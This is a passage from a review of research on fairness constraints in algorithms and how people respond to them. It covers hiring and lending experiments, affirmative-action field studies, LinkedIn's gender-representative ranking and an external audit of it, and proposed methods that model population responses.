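| 200 tokens, 10 rounds | 42% | 42% |
| 900 tokens, 10 rounds | 47% | 52% |
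| 200 tokens, 20 rounds | 67% | 63% |

Beliefs may have changed more slowly because participants' screens showed each colour's average investment rate over all previous rounds, including those in which purple workers faced the higher cost. In the sessions with 200 tokens for ten rounds, purple workers invested 7%, 50% and 65% of the time in the first three stages, so their displayed average was only about 41% when the subsidy ended. In the sessions with the longer subsidy it was about 64%, close to the two thirds at which hiring pays. If a lender trained its model on all its past records instead of only the latest ones, the old data would similarly slow changes in the model's predictions.

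Firms' estimates for purple workers were more optimistic than the displayed averages, though. Across firms and workers, 85% of choices were best responses to the participant's own reported beliefs, and 73% were best responses to the displayed history.

Firms also didn't seem to develop a dislike of purple workers. When they acted against their own beliefs, they hired purple workers at least as often as green ones. Dianat and colleagues suspect that real prejudice would make the discrimination worse.

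### When easier access weakens the incentive

A temporary policy can also have the opposite pattern of effects, with investment rising after it ends. Feltovich, Gangadharan and Kidd (2013), in *Implementation and removal of an affirmative-action quota*, tested Coate and Loury's model directly. Participants played workers from the disadvantaged group, and a computer played the firms and the other workers. Workers took the same kind of test, and firms faced the same kind of quota, as in the earlier examples of that model. Participants made investment decisions before the quota, while it was in force and after it ended. The experiment had three versions, with different parameters:

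| Version | Predicted investment under the quota | Predicted investment after its removal |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | Rises to the other group's level | Stays there |
| Patronizing | Rises, but stays below the other group's level | Falls back |
| Worsening | Falls | Recovers |

Feltovich and colleagues found that participants in their experiment invested considerably more than the theory predicted throughout, but that most changes went in the predicted direction. Dianat and colleagues report that workers in that experiment invested significantly more after the quota ended than while it was in force. In Dianat and colleagues' own experiment, purple workers invested less once the subsidy ended.

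The difference lies in when training pays off. In Coate and Loury's model, training pays only by helping a worker get the better job, so a worker who is certain to get it has no reason to train. In Dianat and colleagues' game, firms cannot test workers, so training cannot improve a worker's chance of being hired. It pays off only once the worker is hired, when a trained worker earns 200 tokens more than an untrained one. A worker who is certain to be hired therefore gains 200 tokens by training, while one with an even chance loses 100 on average.

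Guaranteed access gives workers the strongest incentive in one design and no incentive in the other. But Coate and Loury's theory predicts a rise after removal only in the worsening version, so the design allows such a rise but doesn't guarantee it. The firms also differed. In Feltovich and colleagues' experiment, a computer updated the firms' beliefs after each round, which removed the human stubbornness that Dianat and colleagues observed.

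A real qualification, such as a degree, can often help someone both get a job and do well in it. To predict how a lower cut-off will affect investment, an institution would need to know how much of the benefit depends on passing the selection and how much comes later.

### Do people leave a lender that treats them unfairly?

Models of departure assume that people stop using a system that serves them badly. *Understanding Decision Subjects' Fairness Perceptions and Retention in Repeated Interactions* (Gemalmaz and Yin, 2022) tested a version of this assumption with 809 online participants. Each played a small business owner who was randomly assigned a credit score and a group, red or blue. Applying for a loan cost 50 coins, and an approved application earned 100. Everyone had to apply in the first round and could then continue for up to nine more rounds or leave for good. After each round,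 players saw how the bank's AI system had treated more than a thousand simulated applicants from the two groups.

Half the credit scores in the game counted as high. The fair system gave both groups the same chance of approval, and the unfair one favoured red. An application is worthwhile on average only if the chance of approval is above 50%, so the rules imply these expected gains:

| | Approval with a high score | Expected gain | Approval with a low score | Expected gain |
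|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair system, both groups | 70% | +20 coins | 30% | −20 coins |
| Unfair system, red | 90% | +40 coins | 40% | −10 coins |
| Unfair system, blue | 50% | 0 coins | 20% | −30 coins |

Blue players under the unfair system applied in about 0.7 fewer rounds than players under the fair system (p = 0.023) and judged their system less fair. Red players under the unfair system applied in about 0.6 more rounds, although this difference was only marginally significant. The two effects nearly cancelled out, so a lender that tracked only its total number of applicants would have seen almost no change.

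Blue players may have left because the system was unfair or because it rarely approved them. The payoffs suggest the second reason could matter most among players with high scores, since bias removed their expected profit, while players with low scores lost money by applying under either system. Consistent with this, being in the disfavoured group seemed to shorten participation more for players with higher scores, but this result was also only marginally significant.

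Gemalmaz and Yin ran a second study to separate the two reasons. Every player was in the red group and had the same chances of approval, and only the treatment of the blue group varied. Whether players stayed depended mainly on their own prospects. The blue group's treatment affected how fair players thought the system was.

If real applicants behave like this, the absolute level of service a group receives determines how many of its members stay, as the models of departure assume. A lender that equalised approval rates by refusing more red applicants would satisfy demographic parity without keeping more blue ones. Complaints would also predict departures poorly, because people may resent a system but keep using it.

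The effect on staying may not be robust. In three later loan experiments by the same researchers, with 368, 713 and 416 people, players could also try to improve their qualifications. Bias did not change their willingness to improve or to stay, although people in the disfavoured group again judged the system less fair. The chance to improve may give people a reason to stay despite poor odds, but comparing separate experiments cannot confirm this.

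Even a small effect could matter if it lasted. If the average stay fell from 7 rounds to 6.3 while newcomers kept arriving at a steady rate, the group would end up a tenth smaller. The game could not show whether retraining the bank's system would then drive more of the group away, because neither the system nor the players' credit scores changed in response to what happened.

### Employers faced with a fairer ranking

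Some systems only advise a person, who makes the final choice. The system's output can satisfy a fairness constraint exactly, but the constraint's effect still depends on how that person responds. Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju (2020) studied this in *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?* with 1,079 online participants who acted as employers. For each of three jobs (helping someone move house, staffing an event and shopping), participants saw a list of ten candidates based on real profiles from the odd-jobs platform TaskRabbit and ranked their top four.

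Every list had seven men and three women. Some participants saw the platform's own ranking, which placed most of the women in the bottom half. Others saw a random order, or a fairness-adjusted ranking with women in second, fourth and sixth place. The table shows the percentage of choices that went to women.

| Job | First choice: platform / random / adjusted | All four choices: platform / random / adjusted |
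|---|---|---|
| Moving | 10.3 / 22.0 / 27.7 | 23.3 / 27.3 / 28.5 |
| Event staffing | 15.6 / 22.3 / 28.7 | 29.9 / 30.5 / 32.4 |
| Shopping | 20.7 / 24.5 / 27.8 | 28.5 / 31.3 / 32.9 |

The adjusted ranking helped women in all three jobs, mainly by making them employers' first choice more often. This matters a great deal when there is only one vacancy, but women's share of all four choices rose by only about two to five percentage points. A random order produced at least half of the gain in first choices, so much of the benefit came from no longer placing women near the bottom.

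Sühr and colleagues conclude that fair ranking works less well where employers have a persistent gender preference, as they did for moving jobs. Women's gains from fair ranking do not show this, since they were largest for moving. Employers' preferences seem instead to have limited the share of choices that women reached. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders, so that three men competed with seven women, the men received 30.9% of all choices for moving under fair ranking, compared with 28.5% for women in the original version. In the other two jobs, women did better as the minority than men did.

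The effect of the adjusted ranking also depended on the candidates' records. In one set of profiles, the men had completed about 300 tasks on average and the women about 60, and the ranking raised women's share of employers' choices for moving jobs only from 16.5% to 18.4%. In a set where hardly anyone had any experience, it raised their share from 11.9% to 21.6%. In a third set, the women's records were at least as good as the men's. Employers already chose women for more than 40% of places in every job, and the ranking made little consistent difference.

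Sühr and colleagues attribute the small effect in that third set partly to employers who were already trying to balance their choices. In a sample of written explanations, about 12% of employers said they had deliberately aimed for gender parity. Some favoured men for one job and made up for it in another. Such employers may do less balancing of their own when an algorithm does it for them. An engineer who assumed that employers would follow a new ranking as they followed the old one would then overestimate its effect.

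A balanced shortlist can fail to increase the number of women hired, even if employers have no gender preference. Parasurama and Ipeirotis (2025), in *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity*, show that the shortlist has less effect on the final hire when the algorithm's screening criteria closely match the hiring manager's. Suppose an algorithm shortlists the two highest-scoring men, with 90 and 85 points, and the two highest-scoring women, with 80 and 75. A manager who values exactly what the score measures will hire a man. If the manager looks for something unrelated to the score, a woman is as likely to be hired as a man.

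Sühr and colleagues' experiment did not follow candidates beyond one set of employer choices. On a real platform, being hired adds to a worker's record of completed tasks, which employers in the experiment valued, so a few extra first choices could improve women's later chances. Whether they do depends on how the platform ranks people after they have gained experience.

### Small stakes, short sessions and invented groups

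Participants lost little money by making mistakes in these experiments. In Dianat and colleagues' game, a firm that hired an untrained worker without a subsidy earned $8 less than if it had refused. But only one round counted towards the final payment, so in a 40-round session the expected loss from each such hire was 20 cents. A loan in Gemalmaz and Yin's first study was worth 30 cents. Sühr and colleagues told employers that a 15-cent bonus depended on their recommendations, but paid it to everyone who made a reasonable attempt.

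Low stakes could bias the results in either direction. Participants acting as employers lose nothing by making a poor hire, so they might try harder to balance their choices than real employers would. Players also lose almost nothing by quitting a simulated bank, while a real applicant may have no other lender. But a real applicant with a competing offer would leave sooner than a player with nowhere else to go.

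The short sessions matter most for the finding about beliefs. Firms in the laboratory had at most 20 rounds to revise their opinion of purple workers while the subsidy was in force. Real employers may have years, and may come to know the people they hire. But they may meet few members of a small group, and they rarely learn how the people they turned away would have performed, whereas firms in the experiment saw whether each worker had trained, even after refusing to hire them. The results therefore show that a policy can change behaviour quickly without changing beliefs, but not how long a real policy would take to change beliefs.

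Participants have no prior opinions about invented groups such as "purple" workers, so Dianat and colleagues could be confident that the gap came from the history they had created. But invented groups lack the loyalties and experience of discrimination that real ones have. Someone who has faced prejudice for years might abandon a biased lender sooner than a player who has just been assigned to the "blue" group, or might expect bias and carry on. Sühr and colleagues used real gender categories, but their candidates were only profiles and could not respond.

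The experiments also showed that participants broadly followed incentives, but more slowly and less completely than perfectly rational agents would. When training always lost purple workers money, 40% of them still invested at least once in ten rounds. When the 900-token subsidy meant that hiring them was always the better choice for firms, they invested in only 69% of their decisions, because they also had to trust firms to see this. Participants in Feltovich and colleagues' experiment invested too much, as did those in an earlier laboratory test of the same model (Kidd, Carlin and Pot, 2008).

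However, the researchers chose those payoffs, just as modellers choose the rules of a simulation, and the payoffs determined whether easier access strengthened or weakened the incentive to invest. Such an experiment can show that people respond to either incentive, but to learn which one a real institution creates, we need evidence from people preparing for something they care about, such as the randomized mathematics contest in the next section.

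## Field evidence and deployed systems

Schools, employers and governments gave preference to disadvantaged groups long before engineers put fairness constraints into algorithms, so their policies provide the longest records of how people respond to group-based rules. Some of these policies led beneficiaries to study harder and others led them to study less, and some gains lasted after the policy ended. There is much less evidence from deployed algorithms. LinkedIn has published a large experiment with fair ranking, but it lasted three weeks and measured recruiters' responses rather than candidates'.

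### A mathematics contest with a quota

*Affirmative Action and Human Capital Investment* (Cotton, Hickman and Price, 2014) describes a contest for 992 students in ten Utah schools, with cash prizes for the best scores in a national mathematics exam. The students took a practice exam and then had ten days to study. The researchers randomly assigned each student to one of two versions. In the mixed version, seventh-graders competed with eighth-graders and fifth-graders with sixth-graders, and the top 30% won between $4 and $34. In the quota version, each grade competed separately for the same range of prizes. The lower grade in each pair stood in for a disadvantaged group, because its students had studied mathematics for one year less. The quota was a form of demographic parity, since it gave prizes to 30% of each grade.

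The researchers also set up a website with 125 practice problems and recorded who used it. These are their estimates for the lower grades, adjusted for practice scores and school:

| | Mixed contest | Quota | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the practice website | 7% | 16% | 0.009 |
| Average minutes on the website | 3.0 | 8.6 | 0.046 |
| Average practice questions attempted | 1.3 | 2.6 | 0.20 |
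| Final exam score, out of 25 | 8.1 | 8.8 | 0.030 |

The quota raised use of the website by 119%, time spent on it by 181% and exam scores by 0.22 standard deviations. It had no significant effect on the older students. The gap between seventh- and eighth-graders shrank from 0.44 standard deviations to 0.09 under the quota, and from 0.50 to 0.37 in the mixed contest.

Practice on the website probably explains only a small part of the higher scores. If the whole gain had come from the extra 9% of students who used it, each would have gained about seven points on an exam where the average score was below nine. Students may also have studied elsewhere or tried harder on the day. Absences from the final exam probably made the quota's effect look smaller. More of the lower-grade students missed the exam in the mixed contest (17%) than under the quota (11%), and those who missed it in the mixed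 contest had weaker practice scores.

In Coate and Loury's model, a quota can weaken the incentive to acquire skills, and everyone who meets the standard gets a good job. Cotton, Hickman and Price (2020), in *Affirmative Action, Shifting Competition, and Human Capital Accumulation*, instead model a contest for a fixed set of prizes, in which people who are too far behind their rivals give up. A quota gives the disadvantaged group closer rivals, so most of them try harder, but the strongest few can try less hard because they would have won good prizes anyway. In the paper's field experiment in Utah, if practice scores had decided the prizes, roughly a fifth of seventh-graders would have won one in the mixed contest, compared with 30% under the quota. The final scores suggested a small decline among the strongest students, but the sample was too small to confirm it.

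A constraint on a classifier is most like this quota when the number of places is fixed, as in university admissions. A lender that accepts everyone above a cut-off is closer to Coate and Loury's model. The Utah students also knew the rule and could see how their practice scores compared with their rivals', whereas loan applicants may not know that a constraint exists. The contest ran only once, so nobody retrained a model on the results.

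### Guaranteed college places in Chile

A much larger trial found the opposite effect on effort. Chile's PACE programme guaranteed a place at a selective college to students in disadvantaged schools who finished in the top 15% of their class. The government chose the schools at random from those eligible, so *Beliefs and the Incentive Effects of Preferential College Admissions* (Tincani, Kosse and Miglino, 2026) could compare 9,006 students in 128 schools, half of which had the programme.

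PACE raised enrolment at selective colleges by 3.0 percentage points, a 35% increase. Five years after school, the share of students who had graduated or were still enrolled was 1.5 percentage points higher than in the other schools. But the programme lowered students' effort and achievement at school by 0.1 standard deviations, including among students with little chance of finishing in the top 15%. Because assignment was random, these differences can be attributed to the programme.

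Both PACE and the Utah quota rewarded students for their rank within a group, so the difference may come from what students believed about their rank. In Utah, the researchers told students how they had done compared with their competitors. In Chile, many students overestimated their position, and those who thought they were well above the PACE threshold reduced their effort most. They also saw little connection between working hard at school and succeeding at college. But the two studies differ in many other ways, including the students' ages and the size of the reward.

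Tincani and colleagues used a model fitted to the trial to simulate how students would have responded if their beliefs had been accurate. If students in both sets of schools had held accurate beliefs, PACE would not have reduced effort, because it would have made college attainable for more students who worked for it. But correcting beliefs only in the PACE schools would have reduced effort there further, since false optimism about admission and college was partly what kept students working. Telling students only that effort at school helps them stay in college would have made the decline smaller without reducing enrolment. So even an accurate model of how an admission rule changes people's real chances can predict the wrong response if it assumes that they know those chances.

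PACE differs from a typical fairness constraint because it added college places instead of redistributing existing ones. Some beneficiaries were still harmed. In *How Far Can Inclusion Go?*, Carlana, Miglino and Tincani (2024) found that students who only just qualified for the programme later had higher dropout rates and worse results in the labour market.

### Other admission policies

Preferences can also affect whether students stay in education and apply to college. In 2012, Brazil required its federal universities to reserve places for students from public schools, including some for low-income and Black applicants. *Shifting Pathways* (Mello, Melo and Santos, 2026) compares areas where the number of reserved places rose a lot with areas where it rose less. Among the students it targeted, the law increased school completion by 2.7% and participation in the national entrance exam by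 5.1%. Among other students, exam participation fell by 2.6%.

An analysis of existing applicants misses this feedback, because the policy changed who applied. The students who lost places also adapted. Their enrolment at federal universities fell by 7.3%, but their enrolment at private ones rose by 5.8%, and more of them graduated on time. A federal university's own records would show that these students were gone, but not where they went or whether they graduated.

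A US Supreme Court ruling allowed universities in three states to use racial preferences again. *Affirmative Action and Precollege Human Capital* (Akhtari, Bau and Laliberté, 2024) found that the change narrowed racial gaps in school grades, attendance and college applications in Texas, one of the three states. The improvements among minority students were concentrated in the top half of the test-score distribution, where the policy most increased the rewards of studying.

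Mello and colleagues describe the wider evidence on preparation for college as mixed, with positive, null and negative effects in different settings. The theory predicts this variation. The Brazilian and Texan studies did not randomize the policies, so their results depend on the assumption that the places or groups they compared would have changed in similar ways without the policies.

### What remains when a preference ends

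In Dianat and colleagues' laboratory experiment, employers resumed discriminating when their subsidy ended. Miller (2017), in *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action*, found a different pattern among real US employers. A 1965 presidential order required firms with large federal contracts to make a "good faith" effort to employ minorities at least in proportion to their share of the qualified local workforce. Firms often gain and lose federal contracts, so Miller could follow the same workplaces before, during and after the obligation. His main sample contained 36,030 workplaces between 1978 and 2004, which he compared with others that never had such a contract.

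Before a workplace's first contract, the Black share of its employees followed the same trend as in the comparison group. Five years after that contract began, the share was about 0.8 percentage points higher than it would have been on that trend, or one or two more Black employees at the sample's average workplace of 170. In the five years after a workplace lost its contractor status, the share rose by another 0.8 points, though growth slowed from about 0.32 points a year before the obligation ended to 0.17 afterwards.

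The effect lasted just as long in workplaces that never won another contract, so preparing for future contracts probably doesn't explain it. Black workers are also unlikely to have acquired more skills in response, because the rules at a single workplace barely change what a skill is worth in the wider labour market. Miller argues that the obligation led employers to invest in better ways of judging applicants, such as job tests, trained personnel staff and links with schools. Once an employer has paid for these, it has reason to keep using them. He presents some evidence for this explanation but cannot rule out others, such as a change in employers' beliefs about Black workers.

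Police departments provide a similar case. *Does Temporary Affirmative Action Produce Persistent Effects?* (Amalia Miller and Segal, 2012; Conrad Miller wrote the 2017 study) examined hiring under affirmative action that followed discrimination lawsuits. Black employment rose 4.5 to 6.2 percentage points relative to national trends, and the gains did not erode in the 15 years after the policies ended.

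The contractor rule seems to have later lost its effect. *Is Affirmative Action in Employment Still Effective in the 21st Century?* (2022) applied a method based on Miller's to data from 2000 to 2014 and found no change in hiring or employment shares for any minority group. Even randomly assigned audits made no difference, which suggests that the government enforced the rule weakly. Miller's result is therefore evidence that temporary obligations can have lasting effects, but not that they usually do.

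Employers could choose how to meet this obligation, and one way was to become better at recognising qualified applicants. A fairness constraint can only change which scores lead a classifier to accept someone. If a lender removed the constraint and retrained its model, the old cut-offs might return at once, but the lender would still have repayment records for people it would otherwise have refused. Those records could have a lasting effect similar to the one Miller describes if they made predictions more accurate for a group the model had underestimated, or the opposite effect if they mostly recorded defaults.

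### LinkedIn's representative ranking

LinkedIn's Talent Search gives recruiters a ranked list of candidates who match their criteria. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems with Application to LinkedIn Talent Search* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) describes how the company added a gender constraint to this ranking. For each search, the system calculates the share of women among all candidates who meet the recruiter's criteria. It then aims for the same share at every point in the ranking, so that the first 10, 25 and 100 results all reflect that pool.

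The method fills the list from the top. At each position, it calculates how many women and how many men should have appeared by then. Each group's minimum is its target rounded down, and its maximum is the target rounded up. If either group is below its minimum, the next place goes to that group's highest-scoring remaining candidate. Otherwise, it goes to the highest-scoring remaining candidate from any group below its maximum.

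Suppose that 40% of qualified candidates are women, but the machine-learned model gives every man a higher score than any woman. The method then places women third, fifth, eighth and tenth. The first ten results contain four women, but the first two contain none and the first seven only two. This ranking satisfies the constraint because the method rounds down the minimum number of women required at each point in the list. If the scores favour men, the rounding does too, but it always leaves women less than one place short of 40%, so it matters in the first few results and hardly at all by the hundredth.

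In 2018, LinkedIn tested the method for three weeks on hundreds of thousands of recruiters, giving a random half of them the new ranking. The share of searches with representative results rose from 33% to 95%. In the first 100 results, the less well represented gender received on average about 99% of its proportional share, up from about 77%. The number of messages recruiters sent and the number candidates accepted did not change significantly. LinkedIn then introduced the ranking for all Recruiter users.

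The experiment shows that the constraint worked in the short term and didn't reduce recruiters' use of the service. It provides much less evidence about whether women benefited. Geyik and colleagues report the total number of accepted messages, but not how many came from women, and they don't report interviews or hires. The total could have stayed the same even if women's share of accepted messages had risen from 30% to 33%. In Sühr and colleagues' experiment, employers' choices changed much less than the ranking did, which gives some reason to expect a smaller effect on hiring than on the search results.

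This experiment also could not detect most of the induced dynamics that earlier sections describe. LinkedIn randomized the recruiters, not the candidates, so the same woman could appear in the old ranking for one recruiter and in the new one for another. If she changed her behaviour, for example by updating her profile more often because she received more messages, the change would affect both halves of the experiment, and comparing them would not reveal it.

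The constraint's target is also based on the current candidate pool. If women left LinkedIn and their share of qualified candidates fell from 40% to 30%, the target would fall to 30% too, and results that matched it would still count as representative. The health app had the same weakness, since it kept satisfying demographic parity while one group of users shrank.

### An outside audit

Behzad, Devic and colleagues (2026), in *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search*, tested LinkedIn's candidate search without the company's help. Between December 2024 and May 2025, they ran 78 searches from New York using a cheaper version of the recruiting service and collected the rankings of about 26,000 candidates. They inferred gender mostly from first names, and the results matched their manual labels in 95% of the cases they checked.

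In nearly every search for a specific position, women were under-represented in the first 25 results. The gap shrank further down the list and was close to zero after about rank 75, which is consistent with LinkedIn still using some form of representative ranking. But recruiters pay most attention to the first results, so a gap there could matter even if the list as a whole is balanced.

Behzad and colleagues also compared their results with the MinSkew figure LinkedIn published in 2019. MinSkew is the logarithm of the ratio of the worse-off gender's share of the top results to its share of the pool. LinkedIn reported an average of −0.011 for the first 100 results. The audit found significantly lower values at ranks 25, 50, 75 and 100.

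This comparison is weaker evidence than the gap itself. One gender or the other is always at or below its proportional share, so MinSkew can never be positive, and random errors push its average down. Suppose a search has a large pool of candidates and its first 100 results include 40 women, exactly their proportional share. If an auditor mislabels 5% of candidates at random, the measured MinSkew will average about −0.04 instead of 0. But such errors would make men appear under-represented about as often as women, and the audit consistently found that women were under-represented. The auditors also corrected for the inability of a short list to match every percentage exactly. However, their correction assumes the best possible rounding, so it would not remove a gap caused by LinkedIn's method rounding against women.

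When the same searches were repeated over five days, women dropped out of the first 25 and first 50 results more often than men did, by about seven percentage points on average. A woman who appeared in a balanced list might therefore be gone when the recruiter returned two days later. Replacing one person changes a smaller group by a larger percentage, which could have explained the difference, but Behzad and colleagues found no association between turnover and group size. They could not tell whether candidates had dropped out because the system had reshuffled the results or because they had been hired, in which case women's higher turnover would be a good sign.

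Neither finding shows that the constraint undermined itself by changing the population. It could have, because LinkedIn's scores partly reflect how likely a candidate is to respond to a recruiter, and earlier rankings affect who gets the chance to respond. But the labour market, LinkedIn's members and probably its software also changed between 2018 and 2025, and the auditors used a different version of the service, which mostly shows people connected to the account holder. The gap near the top could also have existed from the start. To attribute it to the constraint's effect on the population, one would need to know that it grew after LinkedIn introduced the ranking and grew less where the ranking was not in use.

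The audit also cannot show whether the constraint backfired. Only a third of searches were representative before LinkedIn introduced it, so women may be under-represented in the first 25 results and still be better off than they would be without it.

### Which data would reveal a backfire

An institution that wants to know whether a constraint has backfired needs to follow more than the decisions it constrains. For a recruiting platform, the relevant records are in several hands:

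| What might change | Records that would show it | Who holds them |
|---|---|---|
| Women's place in the results | Rankings by gender over several years | The platform, though auditors can collect samples |
| Women's opportunities | Messages, interviews and hires by gender | The platform for messages, employers for most of the rest |
| Who takes part | New members, profile updates and departures by gender | The platform |
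| Women's qualifications | Training, degrees and job histories | Schools, employers and government agencies |

Even a complete set of these records would not show what would have happened without the constraint. The platform could find out by introducing the constraint earlier in some randomly chosen occupations or cities than in others, and following the candidates for years. Most candidates would face only one version of the ranking, unlike in LinkedIn's experiment. Some would still search across cities or change occupation, which would weaken the comparison. LinkedIn lost the simplest opportunity for such a test when it extended the ranking to every recruiter, although it could still vary the method in future.

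For race, the platform may lack the necessary records. Behzad and colleagues report that only about 6% of LinkedIn's US members have stated their race or ethnicity in its survey, so the company estimates race and ethnicity from surnames, locations and the survey answers. It produces group totals and then discards the individual estimates, which protects members' privacy but would make it difficult to follow the same people over several years.

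The studies of Chilean schools and American contractors were possible because governments collected data whether or not a policy was in force. Chile's education ministry had records of students in both sets of schools, from ninth grade until five years after they left. In the United States, private employers above a certain size had to report the racial composition of their workforce every year, even if they had no federal contracts. The reports did not record hires or departures, so Miller could not tell how much of the lasting change came from hiring and how much from lower turnover. Contractors had to keep records of applicants, hires, promotions and departures for each minority group, which could have been used to separate the two. But the government examined those records only when it reviewed a workplace, and in 2004 it reviewed about 1% of the workplaces covered.

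## Tests of methods that model the population's response

An institution that knew how people would respond to its rules could choose a rule that suits the population that rule will create, not just the current one. Researchers have proposed several methods for this. Some require a full model of the response in advance, while others learn it by trying out policies. So far, their designers have tested them only mathematically or in simulations.

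### A temporary quota for entry-level jobs

Hu and Chen (2017), in *A Short-term Intervention for Long-term Fairness in the Labor Market*, designed a hiring rule meant to become unnecessary. Workers in their model start in a temporary job market and later move to a permanent one. Employers must satisfy demographic parity when they hire for temporary jobs, but in the permanent market they can hire anyone with a good enough record.

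The two groups have the same natural ability, but a smaller share of group B has recently done well in skilled jobs. Hu and Chen assume that this poor record makes education more costly for B's next generation, so fewer of them become qualified and the record stays poor. Using the same hiring standard for both groups preserves the cycle, because it shuts out able people in B who face high costs. Under demographic parity, employers set a lower educational standard for B and recruit people of equal ability from both groups.

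Suppose 78% of qualified recruits and 48% of unqualified ones do well at work. If 70% of group A's recruits are qualified and 50% of group B's, then 69% of A's and 63% of B's do well. The 20-point gap in qualifications becomes a 6-point gap in performance. If this performance gap leads to a gap of at most 6 points in the next generation's qualifications, the groups converge. Hu and Chen prove that the groups do converge, after which employers would hire equal shares even without the quota.

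The proof assumes that a gap in performance never causes a larger gap in qualifications. If each point of difference in performance caused four points of difference in qualifications, the 6-point gap in performance would cause a 24-point gap in qualifications, and inequality would grow. A government would need to measure this effect before relying on a temporary quota.

Hu and Chen also prove that the quota eventually benefits some workers and harms nobody when employers want more good workers than they can find but cannot raise wages. Under those conditions, the people in group A whom the quota displaces would not have performed well enough to get permanent jobs anyway. They still lose their temporary jobs, but the comparison leaves out that loss. Hu and Chen acknowledge that outcomes may be unfair by any standard before the groups converge. They did not simulate the model or test it on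 data. Evidence from real and laboratory employers is mixed on whether the gains from temporary preferences last.

### Cut-offs that follow the gap

In Raab and Liu's model, where people imitate successful peers, a common cut-off preserves the gap in qualification rates. They proposed a correction called feedback control. The lender starts from the common cut-off and shifts each group's cut-off in proportion to the current gap. For two groups of equal size, the shifts are

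$$\Delta\varphi_B = \frac{\varepsilon\,(Q_A-Q_B)}{2\,Q_B(1-Q_B)}, \qquad \Delta\varphi_A = -\frac{\varepsilon\,(Q_A-Q_B)}{2\,Q_A(1-Q_A)}$$

where $\varepsilon$ sets the strength of the correction. The less qualified group gets the stricter cut-off. Fewer of its unqualified members then receive loans, so fewer of their peers copy them. The denominators adjust for how quickly each group responds, so that B's gain matches A's loss and the average qualification rate stays the same.

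With the payoffs from Raab and Liu's main simulation, a common cut-off leads to qualification rates of about 58% in A and 28% in B. This is what one round of feedback control does from there, with $\varepsilon$ at 0.1:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Common cut-off | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Adjusted cut-off | −0.03 | 0.10 |
| Qualified people accepted | 84.8% | 81.5% |
| Unqualified people accepted | 16.6% | 13.5% |
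| Qualification rate before | 57.8% | 28.1% |
| Qualification rate after | 55.9% | 30.0% |

The gap shrinks by about an eighth in each round and halves in about five rounds. The violations of equalized odds start at just over three percentage points and shrink with the gap. Once the groups are equal, the lender can return to a common cut-off and the groups will stay equal. Raab and Liu's simulation, with the same payoffs and $\varepsilon$, also led to equal qualification rates. Separate profit-maximising cut-offs close the gap too, but from a similar starting point they accept unqualified people in A about 16 percentage points more often than in B.

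Qualified people in B are among those harmed, because the lender now refuses them slightly more often. Raab and Liu suggest lowering all cut-offs together, so that nobody loses a loan they would have received before. In the example, this would return B's cut-off to 0.03, where B's qualification rate does not change. In the first round, the gap would then narrow only because A's rate fell to 54%.

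The lender needs to know each group's qualification rate, including among people it refuses. If the population has settled at a stable mix of qualified and unqualified people, the lender does not need to know the payoffs, because a stricter cut-off always encourages qualification there. Away from a stable mix, feedback control can widen the gap between groups. With the tipping-point payoffs discussed earlier for this model and starting rates of 60% and 30%, it would widen the gap from 30 points to 30.9 in one round, compared with 30.1 under a common cut-off.

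### Learning from small tests on users

Some methods estimate the response as they go. Raab, Boczar and colleagues (2024), in *Fair Participation via Sequential Policies*, studied services whose users can leave. The firm tries to solve

$$\min_\theta\; L(\theta, D(\theta)) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V(\theta, D(\theta)) \le \varepsilon$$

where $V$ is the variance in participation rates between groups. An ordinary fairness constraint cannot control this quantity, because it treats the set of users as fixed.

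The firm doesn't know $D(\theta)$, but it can run A/B tests, which give randomly chosen users slightly different versions of the service. In each round, it estimates how small changes would affect total loss and participation. If participation is too unequal, it considers only changes that should reduce the inequality. It then looks for a permitted change that lowers total loss.

To see what such tests can reveal, suppose the video service from the earlier section on participation makes recommendations with a quality of 0.80 for group 1 and 0.60 for group 2. At those levels, 97% of group 1 and 40% of group 2 use it. The table shows how much total value rises if the firm improves quality by 0.01 for one group.

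| Group that gets the improvement | Gain if participation stays fixed | Gain after participation responds |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 0.010 | 0.014 |
| Group 2 | 0.004 | 0.034 |

A firm that ignores the response would favour group 1, and one that measures it would favour group 2.

Raab and colleagues tested the method on US census data and film ratings. They trained 100 classifiers with different priorities to find out how well a firm could serve each group, and assumed a participation curve like the video service's. They compared the method with two others over 30 rounds. One treated the users as fixed, and the other anticipated their response when minimising loss but not when measuring fairness. The new method reached a fair solution in every experiment, while the others rarely did.

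These results are weak evidence of how often a real firm would need the method, because the researchers chose starting points and participation curves to illustrate a range of outcomes. The method also guarantees only a local optimum, which is better than similar policies but not necessarily the best overall. Participation can become less equal on the way to that optimum, as it did in a test with three income groups. Raab and colleagues acknowledge that real estimates would be noisy and that the noise could temporarily increase both loss and inequality.

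### Reinforcement learning with unknown dynamics

Yin, Raab and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Fairness with Unknown Dynamics*, used reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm learns from the results of its own decisions. Its objective covers $H$ rounds:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{\tau=1}^{H} r_\tau\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{\tau=1}^{H} (1-V_\tau)\Big] \ge \tilde{c}$$

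Here $\pi$ is the policy, $r_\tau$ is the reward in round $\tau$, $V_\tau$ is the disparity in that round and $\tilde{c}$ is the required total. The disparity can be a violation of demographic parity or the gap in qualification rates. Because the constraint applies to the total, the algorithm may allow more disparity in early rounds if there is less later. The next section considers this tradeoff.

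Their algorithm, L-UCBFair, estimates how each choice of cut-offs will affect future reward and fairness. It favours choices it has rarely tried, so that it learns about them, and puts more weight on fairness when its estimates fall short of the requirement. Yin and colleagues measure its performance by *regret*, the reward it loses compared with the best policy that meets the constraint, and *distortion*, the amount by which cumulative fairness falls short. They prove that after $K$ episodes of $H$ rounds each, both are very likely to be at most of the order of

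$$H^2\sqrt{d^3K}$$

where $d$ is the number of features the algorithm uses to describe the population and the policy. The bound on the average shortfall per episode therefore halves when the number of episodes quadruples.

This bound may be too loose to be reassuring in practice. No algorithm can lose more than $H$ in an episode, since the reward in each round is between 0 and 1. Even if the constants in the bound were 1, it would improve on that limit only after about $H^2d^3$ episodes. With 100 rounds per episode and ten features, that is ten million episodes. If a lender changed its policy every month, a single episode would last more than eight years. Regret also compares policies from the state in which each episode begins, so it does not fully count damage carried over from earlier episodes.

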